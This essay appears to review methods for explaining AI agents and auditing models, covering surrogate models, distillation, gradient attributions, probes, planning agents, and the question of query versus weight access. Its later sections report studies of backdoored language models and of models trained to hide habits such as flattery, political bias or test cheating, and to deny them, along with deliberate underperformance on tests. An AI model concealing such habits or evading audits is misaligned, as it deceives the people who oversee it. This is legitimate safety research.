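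He also considered correlated information. Suppose a judge sees a pupil's school grades and the father's IQ but ignores the IQ. Hoffman argued that the formula would not give the IQ any credit. With the IQ as item 1, the grades as item 2 and the judgement as item 0, the weight on the IQ is

$$\beta_1=\frac{r_{01}-r_{02}\,r_{12}}{1-r_{12}^2}$$

where each *r* is the correlation between two items. If the IQ is related to the judgement only through the grades, then *r*₀₁ equals *r*₀₂*r*₁₂ and the weight is zero. This works as long as the two items sometimes come apart. For the warehouse robot's obstacle and light, *r*₁₂ is 1, and the formula gives zero divided by zero.

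A researcher studying a person can also ask how they make their decisions. One psychologist told Hoffman's colleague that he judged sociability from elaborate patterns of test scores. Predictions from a model built to match this description correlated 0.88 with his ratings, but those from a weighted sum did slightly better, at 0.91. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are. But by Hoffman's own reasoning, the psychologist could have been right about his method, because a weighted sum can predict the ratings of a judge who uses patterns.

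Later researchers found the models more useful for making predictions than for explaining the judges. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) wrote that others had used them "probably somewhat inappropriately" to explain how clinicians combine information, but that hardly anyone disputed that they predicted clinicians well. He modelled 29 clinicians who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using 861 personality profiles. A typical clinician's ratings correlated 0.28 with the actual diagnoses, and a typical model's correlated 0.31. Goldberg's explanation was that a model weighs information the same way every time. His data support this. Averaging all 29 clinicians' ratings removes much of their inconsistency, and the average correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, slightly better than the 0.33 for a model of that average. The surrogates that kept the power grid running longer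 than their agent may also have benefited from being more consistent.

The exact weights mattered little. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) reported that even weighted sums with random weights predicted outcomes better than real judges did. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* gives an example in which three facts about graduate applicants, weighted equally, correlated 0.48 with the ratings that faculty later gave them, while the admissions committee's judgements correlated 0.19. These results concern predictions of outcomes rather than of the judges' decisions, but they suggest that the Rashomon effect applies to these models too, so predicting a judge's decisions well is weak evidence that a model has found the weights the judge uses.

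A weighted sum can also hide a pattern in the data. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* reanalysed the clinicians' judgements that Goldberg had used. Models that accounted for the scatter in a patient's scores fitted the judgements better than a weighted sum did. Earlier researchers had missed this because they lacked a good nonlinear model to test. An investigator who fits only one kind of surrogate could make the same mistake, which better analysis of the existing log can correct.

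The approach spread anyway. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) traces much of the later work on "policy capturing" to a related model by Hammond, another psychologist. In medicine, *Clinical Judgment Analysis* (Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and Joyce, 1990) presents such models as showing how much importance doctors attach to each piece of information, the kind of reading Goldberg had questioned.

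### Networks that imitate other networks

Hoffman couldn't observe his judges' thinking to check how closely his formulas matched it. With neural networks, researchers can compare the imitator with the original directly. Most of this work concerns knowledge distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher", usually to get a smaller model that takes less compute to run.

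Students often fail to match even the teacher's outputs. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues trained students on the teacher's full probabilities, not just its choices. Some students had the same architecture as their teacher, so a perfect copy was possible. With a small network that reads handwritten digits, student and teacher agreed on over 99 percent of new images. With a larger network that sorts photographs into 100 classes, they agreed on less than 80 percent, even with many artificial images added to the training data. When the teacher combined five networks, the best agreement among the training recipes compared was 86 percent.

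Students disagreed with their teachers even on the training images, so too little data was not the main cause. In one test, agreement on those images was 79 percent after the usual 300 passes through the data and 83 percent after 5,000. When the researchers set the student's initial weights 37.5 percent of the way from random values to the teacher's, agreement rose to nearly 100 percent, which showed that a matching set of weights existed but ordinary training hadn't found it. Forests learn differently, so they don't have this particular problem.

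One of the study's checks is useful for forests, however. Stanton and colleagues also trained students on a different teacher, and these often agreed with the first teacher almost as well as its own students did. Much of the agreement arose because all the networks were good at the task. An investigator with logs from two agents that do the same job can run the same check. If a surrogate trained on one agent predicts the other almost as well as that agent's own surrogate does, the surrogates' fidelity mostly reflects the job both agents do.

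A student that performs well may also work differently inside. *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compared the language model GPT2 with DistilGPT2, a student with half as many layers. Both models had to continue a number sequence scattered through unrelated text. The researchers disabled one component at a time and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the right number over a wrong one. Both models had components that detected the numbers, moved them to the end of the text and worked out the next one. But disabling the number detector cut the teacher's preference by 33 percent and the student's by 88 percent, because the student had fewer other components that could compensate. The student also had no counterpart to one of the teacher's components and combined the work of two others into one. Two other pairs of models showed similar changes.

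Haskins and Adams conclude that similar performance can conceal large internal differences, but part of their evidence is weaker than it looks. On their measure of internal similarity, BERT and its student score lower than GPT2 and its student (0.89 against 0.95), although they are closer in performance. But BERT was poor at the task and its student slightly preferred the wrong number on average, so the small performance gap is hardly evidence of a shared ability. Most pairs also look similar on this scale, since even two models that were not teacher and student scored 0.77. The disabling experiments are more convincing because they show directly that the student would fail where the teacher would keep working.

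A student can still learn some of its teacher's peculiarities from the teacher's outputs. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) tested students on adversarial images, which had been altered to fool the teacher. The images fooled the students more often than a similar network trained independently, even when the students were no more accurate than that network. A student can therefore pick up weaknesses that ordinary test scores don't reveal. A forest trained on a table of named features is much less likely to do so, since it shares neither the teacher's architecture nor its raw input.

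Training a student to adopt the teacher's methods more reliably requires more than the teacher's outputs. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) trained students to match the teacher's internal components as well as its answers. These students developed mechanisms closer to the teacher's and performed better than students trained on answers alone. This training requires recordings of the teacher's internal activity, which a log of decisions does not contain.

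## What access to the weights adds

Unlike a log of the agent's decisions, access to the weights lets a researcher run unlimited queries and inspect and alter the calculation inside the agent. Queries are enough to find out which inputs change the agent's action, but not how it gets from those inputs to the action.

### Running the robot and reading it

Suppose the warehouse robot's network has a single unit. Write *o* for the obstacle and *l* for the light, each 1 if present and 0 if not. The unit multiplies the obstacle by 10 and the light by 0, subtracts 5 (its bias is −5), and turns the result *z* into a probability of stopping:

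$$z=10\,o+0\,l-5\qquad\qquad P(\text{stop})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With an obstacle, *z* is 5 and the probability is 99.3 percent. Without one, *z* is −5 and the probability is 0.7 percent.

Queries would show that the light makes no difference, but an engineer with the weights can see this without running any, because the light's weight is zero. Reading the weights would still work if the robot had 60 yes-or-no inputs, which have about 10¹⁸ combinations, far too many to test.

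The weights are harder to interpret when the network has a second layer. Suppose one hidden unit computes 10*o* + 3*l*, another computes 3*l*, and the output unit subtracts the second from the first, then subtracts 5. The light has a weight of 3 in both hidden units, but its contributions cancel and the robot behaves as before. An engineer who looked only at the first layer would conclude that the robot reacts to the light. Large networks have many places where such cancellations can occur, so it is wise to check any interpretation of the weights by running the network.

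Access to the weights also lets an engineer repair the robot, which is impossible through queries alone. For example, the engineer can raise the bias to make the robot more cautious.

### When queries do as well as weights

In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested the two gains separately. They trained small networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with a brain haemorrhage. In some of the networks they planted a relationship, such as a risk that rises only once a laboratory value passes 6. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, then had to explain each network and write a simple surrogate for it. In some runs it saw the weights but couldn't run any code. In others it had a calculator that could run the network, with or without seeing the weights.

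Without the calculator, Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights, but it became unreliable at 3,457 weights. With the calculator, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights, and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted. Astra could not see the weights in 18 of those 60 runs, but it was just as accurate in them as in the rest.

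In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) built 32 prediction models from the records of a large stroke trial, planted one flaw in each of 24, and let Astra query them. Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three failures were on the same model, in which the researchers had reversed the effect of a fairly weak risk factor. Giving Astra the weights of two of the models, both neural networks, hardly improved its surrogates, which accounted for 95.1 percent of the variation in the networks' output with the weights and 94.7 percent without them.

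This was a favourable setting for queries because the models had 25 named inputs, the prompt listed the three kinds of flaw to look for, and each flaw changed the predictions for at least about 1 percent of patients. A script written to find these flaws found all 24. Astra also reported many other problems, but 15 percent of those the researchers could check were not in the model.

Repair was the only task in the simulated study that needed the weights, and it was the task Astra did worst. One network underestimated the risk for women farmers over 65 because the training records had left out some of their deaths. Astra was asked to raise the log-odds for this group by 1.6 without changing anyone else's. It raised them by about 1.5 but also shifted other patients' log-odds by 0.2 on average. A short program did slightly better in 0.2 seconds.

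### Attributions from gradients

Several methods use the weights to calculate attributions more directly. They start from the gradient, which measures how much the output changes for a tiny change in each input. One backward pass through the network calculates the gradient for every input. Without the weights, one would have to estimate it by changing the inputs one at a time, which takes 521 queries for a single state with 520 features. This estimate also works only if the agent returns probabilities or scores.

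The gradient at the state itself can be misleading. When the robot faces an obstacle, its probability of stopping is already close to 1, so a slightly "weaker" obstacle would barely change it. The gradient there is only 0.07. Halfway between no obstacle and a full obstacle, it is 2.5. Integrated gradients solves this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input *x′*, such as an empty aisle with the light off, to the actual input *x*:

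$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The attributions add up to the difference between the outputs for *x* and *x′*. For the robot, the obstacle gets 0.99 and the light gets exactly 0.

DeepSHAP compares the activity of each unit with its activity on a reference input, then passes the difference in output back through the layers and divides it among the inputs. Averaged over many references, the resulting attributions approximate Shapley values. With the robot's log as the reference, the obstacle gets an attribution of 0.49 and the light gets 0, close to the interventional values of 0.5 and 0, which the forest got wrong.

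### XRL-Bench

Methods that use the weights have the advantage of working on the agent itself, but a surrogate can still do well against them. *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared seven attribution methods on trained game-playing agents. One was the paper's own TabularSHAP, which needs only a log of states and actions. It fits boosted trees to the log and then applies TreeSHAP to the trees. Three others change the input and measure how the agent's output responds, so they need to query the agent and get back scores or probabilities. The other three, DeepSHAP, integrated gradients and GradientSHAP, need the weights.

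The agents played four games whose states are lists of numbers. Dunk City Dynasty, a commercial basketball game, has 520 features and 52 actions, and its log had 18,889 records. Lunar Lander has 8 features, Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart) has 4, and Flappy Bird has 12. The logs for these three games had between 125,000 and 220,000 records each.

One pair of tests masks features by replacing them with zeros and measures how often the agent still takes the same action. If a method ranks the features well, masking the top ones should change the action and masking the bottom ones should not. The table gives the share of unchanged actions, averaged over every number of masked features. The first figure in each cell is for masking the top features (lower is better), and the second is for masking the bottom ones (higher is better).

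| Method | Access | Dunk City | Lunar Lander | Cart Pole | Flappy Bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | Log | 0.214 / 0.894 | 0.116 / 0.693 | 0.134 / 0.960 | 0.331 / 0.566 |
| TabularLIME | Queries | 0.215 / 0.779 | 0.323 / 0.472 | 0.613 / 0.564 | 0.559 / 0.511 |
| Perturbation saliency | Queries | 0.364 / 0.687 | 0.382 / 0.353 | 0.556 / 0.574 | 0.584 / 0.565 |
| SARFA | Queries | 0.361 / 0.709 | 0.388 / 0.363 | 0.602 / 0.558 | 0.593 / 0.573 |
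| DeepSHAP | Weights | 0.337 / 0.493 | 0.188 / 0.663 | 0.377 / 0.740 | 0.542 / 0.472 |
| GradientSHAP | Weights | 0.326 / 0.523 | 0.203 / 0.614 | 0.268 / 0.827 | 0.631 / 0.517 |
| Integrated gradients | Weights | 0.323 / 0.522 | 0.203 / 0.618 | 0.260 / 0.837 | 0.609 / 0.511 |

TabularSHAP scored best in seven of the eight numeric columns. In Flappy Bird, where the agent does nothing about ten times as often as it flaps, TabularSHAP was the only method whose top-ranked features mattered more to the agent than its bottom-ranked ones.

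Another pair of tests adds a little random noise to the features instead of masking them, and measures how much the agent's output changes. The change should be large when the noise is in the top features and small when it is in the bottom ones.

| Method | Dunk City | Lunar Lander | Cart Pole | Flappy Bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.905 / 0.662 | 5.258 / 4.895 | 0.452 / 0.522 | 3.019 / 1.685 |
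| TabularLIME | 0.954 / 0.274 | 6.179 / 3.755 | 0.646 / 0.329 | 3.017 / 2.038 |
| Perturbation saliency | 0.951 / 0.680 | 4.847 / 5.528 | 0.411 / 0.569 | 2.568 / 2.639 |
| SARFA | 0.952 / 0.665 | 4.953 / 5.169 | 0.503 / 0.569 | 2.598 / 2.671 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.790 / 0.712 | 5.988 / 4.321 | 0.651 / 0.324 | 2.970 / 1.759 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.766 / 0.690 | 5.963 / 4.317 | 0.655 / 0.312 | 2.953 / 1.792 |
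| Integrated gradients | 0.808 / 0.688 | 5.930 / 4.375 | 0.654 / 0.311 | 3.104 / 1.738 |

TabularSHAP did better in only one of these eight comparisons. In Cart Pole, noise in the features it ranked lowest changed the output more than noise in those it ranked highest. Xiong and colleagues attribute the poor results to the noise tests, which they consider imprecise. Another likely reason is that gradient methods have an advantage when a test makes small changes, because gradients measure the response to such changes.

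The masking tests are a form of query test. They show whether a surrogate's ranking predicts which changes alter the agent's action, but they can't show that the trees and the network calculate the action in the same way. Setting features to zero is also an imperfect way to mask them. In Cart Pole, an angle of zero means that the pole is upright, not that its angle is unknown. In the warehouse robot's log, both features are already zero whenever the robot drives on, so half of the records would score the same for any ranking. The records in which the robot stops would still reveal a surrogate that relied on the light, because the robot stops even with the light masked.

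The benchmark also measured how much the attributions change when the input changes slightly. DeepSHAP was the most stable in Lunar Lander and Flappy Bird, integrated gradients in Cart Pole, and TabularSHAP in Dunk City. TabularSHAP took 0.003 seconds per explanation in Dunk City, while GradientSHAP and TabularLIME took about 10 seconds. The benchmark left out TabularSHAP on two Atari games with raw images as input, where DeepSHAP was best at finding the pixels whose removal changed the action.

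The games company NetEase, where the researchers work, uses TabularSHAP even though it has its agents' weights. In the fighting game Naraka: Bladepoint, its bots kept attacking twice before a special move, while experts attack once. The attributions showed that the main reason was a feature marking the special move as unavailable. Engineers traced this to a bug in the game's interface, which didn't register that the bot was still on the ground after an attack. Because the bug affected the agent's input, the engineers didn't have to look inside the network to find it.

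### Probes and patching

Gradient methods still explain an action by its inputs. To study what the network does between input and action, researchers often use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from the network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains that fact in an easily readable form, but this doesn't prove that the network uses it. In the robot's log, the light is on exactly when there is an obstacle, so a probe trained on the unit's activity in the logged states would predict the light perfectly, even though the light's weight is zero. Running the network on an obstacle without a light would reveal the mistake, because the probe would still predict that the light is on.

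Activation patching tests whether some of a network's internal activity affects its behavior. The researcher copies that activity from a run on one input and inserts it into a run on another. The robot stops in a clear aisle when its unit gets the value from a run with an obstacle, but its behavior doesn't change when the value comes from a run with only the light on.

### Plans inside a puzzle-playing agent

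Internal activity can show whether an agent plans its route or follows stored habits, which a log of its decisions can't. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The agent had no built-in planner, but earlier work had shown that it solves more levels when given extra time to compute before its first move. This suggests planning but could have another cause.

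Researchers trained probes to predict two things about each square of the 8-by-8 board: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each probe received only the network's 32 activations for that square. The probes did far better than similar ones trained on the raw board, so the network had computed something about its future moves. The predictions usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, sometimes changed when the first route was blocked, and became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps.

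The researchers then tried to change the plan. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the agent's internal activity so that it represented squares on the short route as never used and the start of the long route as the next step. A change counted as a success if it made the agent solve the level by the long route. The success rate was between 90 and 99 percent for the agent's own path, depending on the layer they altered, and between 56 and 81 percent for the path of a box. Random changes of similar size succeeded at most 34 percent of the time.

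The interventions are the strongest evidence because they show that the agent acts on these routes. The claim that it also evaluates alternatives rests more on examples. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) adds some support from the weights of a Sokoban network. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found parts of the network's memory that store future pushes, and weights that extend those pushes from square to square. At obstacles, negative values spread back along the path and erase its last few steps, which leaves room for another route. They describe their account of the network as partial.

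### Goals inside a maze-solving agent

In an older case, behaviour alone revealed a good deal. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a mouse-and-cheese agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the corner anyway. A simple statistical model predicted whether it would go for the cheese with 82.4 percent accuracy, using three distances, such as that between the cheese and the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4 percent of the time. Fitting the model required only a log of the agent's behaviour in enough varied mazes.

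With access to the weights, the researchers could look for the agent's goal inside the network. About halfway through the network, activity is arranged in 128 grids called channels, and 11 of them were active at the location of the cheese. When the researchers copied in the activity of these channels from a maze with the cheese in a different place, the agent's preferred move at the decision point changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the move changed in 11 percent, so the channels carry mostly, but not only, the location of the cheese.

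Raising just one of the 32,768 activity values at that stage often sent the agent to a chosen spot. But moving the cheese itself steered the agent better than editing all 11 channels, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

### Reading raw weights with a language model

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could tell what small networks do from only a list of their weights. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute repeated and extended the experiments in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026).

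The most impressive result involved a network for the game Breakout that Astra had written by setting each weight by hand instead of training it. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each translated it into ordinary program code without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and both models noticed that the network ignores the bricks. This resembles the robot's zero weight on a larger scale, since all but 815 of the network's 20,486 weights were zero.

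Trained networks were much harder to read. Both models correctly named the games four trained networks played, but most of the clues were in the first layer. Inputs that never occur in training keep their small initial weights, so a simple map of the weights shows where each kind of object appeared on the board. When the researchers trained networks on new games, Astra recovered the layout but mostly missed the rules. For a Whac-A-Mole network, it found all nine holes but described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them, when the player has to stand still to hit one. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) similarly describes such reading as local arithmetic plus prior expectations, not tracing a signal through the network.

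The Turing researchers also hid a backdoor in small language models, which made them produce gibberish when they saw a keyword. Astra, using only the weights, picked the backdoored model out of a pair in all 10 runs when the poisoned data was mixed in throughout training. When the poisoned data came only at the end, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs, which could easily be luck. It never found the keyword or worked out what the backdoor did.

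### Audits for hidden behaviour

Audits of larger language models have also compared looking inside a model with querying it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to admit to it. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the auditor. It could always chat with the target and usually had one extra tool. It made ten guesses after each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

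With chat alone, the auditor found the habit in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tools did not use the target's internals. One had the target continue raw text outside the usual chat format, using many varied openings written by a helper model, and raised the success rate to 58.0 percent. Two similar tools reached 53.2 percent by having the target write the user's messages and 51.6 percent by having it complete an answer that someone else had begun. Without the helper model, none of the three did better than chat.

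Tools that used the target's internal activity helped only with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned their habit from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. They lowered the rate by almost 4 points on models with the stronger training. One tool, which pushed the target's internal activity towards honesty, had an overall success rate of only 22.3 percent because the target often admitted to faults it didn't have, which misled the auditor.

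Individual cases show the same pattern. Some of the models were sceptical of AI regulation. In one version, the auditor detected this by chat in 1 of 16 runs. A tool that breaks internal activity down into nameable features raised this to 8, but two of the query tools raised it to 15. None of the internal tools helped to catch models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. One of the query tools revealed this habit by making the models write users' messages, in which they invented users who worked at Anthropic.

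These figures measure what one auditor could do with each tool, not everything the tool revealed. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the feature tool pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests. The auditor then asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. A better auditor might learn more from the internal tools.

Human auditors have had mixed results too. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 contest in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective, and another in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

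### Several explanations inside one network

Even with all the weights, there can be more than one good explanation. Suppose the robot's network has two units that detect obstacles, A and B, and the robot stops if either is active. An engineer looking for the smallest part of the network that reproduces every decision would find two answers, A alone and B alone. This is the Rashomon effect again, inside the agent. As with related inputs, switching off one unit at a time would miss both, and a large network has far too many groups of units to test them all.

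The 11 cheese channels are a real example of such duplication. Editing one of them had almost as much effect as editing all 11. On one measure of how directly the agent went to the chosen spot, editing one channel scored 0.647 and editing all of them scored 0.695.

Internal measurements can also look more informative than they are. Chlenski and colleagues found that removing a sentence from a prompt disturbed the last layer of different language models by similar amounts, with a median agreement of 0.843. But the median agreement was only 0.201 on how far the disturbance pointed towards "true" or "false". Someone who measured only its size would overestimate how alike the models are.

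An explanation can also be correct about a network without being correct about the world. In the stroke study, Liu and Yang collected 601 unexpected relationships that Astra had extracted from the unaltered models, and only 11 percent of them held in later patients. This doesn't make the explanation of the agent wrong, but a reader could easily mistake such a relationship for a medical discovery.

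### Is black-box access enough for an audit?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that outside auditors need more than queries. Auditors can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter and are likely to miss failures with unusual triggers. With queries alone, they also can't test parts of the system separately, such as a filter that hides bad answers. A developer who knows the tests can train the system to pass them without fixing the underlying problem. And when auditors find a fault, queries reveal little about how to repair it.

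With the weights, auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, which is much more efficient than trial and error. They can also train the model further to see whether dangerous abilities resurface. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to the user's politics. An auditor who can only query the chatbot can show only that it didn't do this in the cases tested. It would be stronger evidence against tailoring if no classifier could tell conservative users from liberal ones by the model's internal activity. But auditors can try only some classifiers, so failing to find one that works doesn't prove that none exists.

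*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit. Black-box audits show how the system behaves, use the same methods whatever is inside it, and carry fewer risks than audits with stronger access. The paper doesn't claim that queries are always enough, and it examines when auditors need more. Liu and Yang add that an audit by queries doesn't require a company to hand over its model.

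The later experiments support the defenders of queries when a fault affects many inputs, as the flaws in the stroke models did. They provide much less evidence about rare triggers, which are central to Casper and colleagues' case. A flaw that affects 1 percent of patients is a thousand times more common than the warehouse robot's response to a barcode that appears once in 100,000 inputs. The backdoor experiments suggest that access to the weights can help with rare triggers, since Astra could sometimes tell that a model was poisoned without knowing the keyword. But Astra had no tools for running or analysing the model, so the experiments don't show how well an auditor with full access would do.

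Companies worry that auditors with full access might leak the weights, but auditors don't need a copy. Casper and colleagues propose an interface through which auditors can run any analysis on the weights, which stay on the developer's servers. Auditors could also work at the developer's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. In either case, auditors should also have access to the training data and the developer's documentation, which can reveal the source of a fault that is hard to find in the weights.
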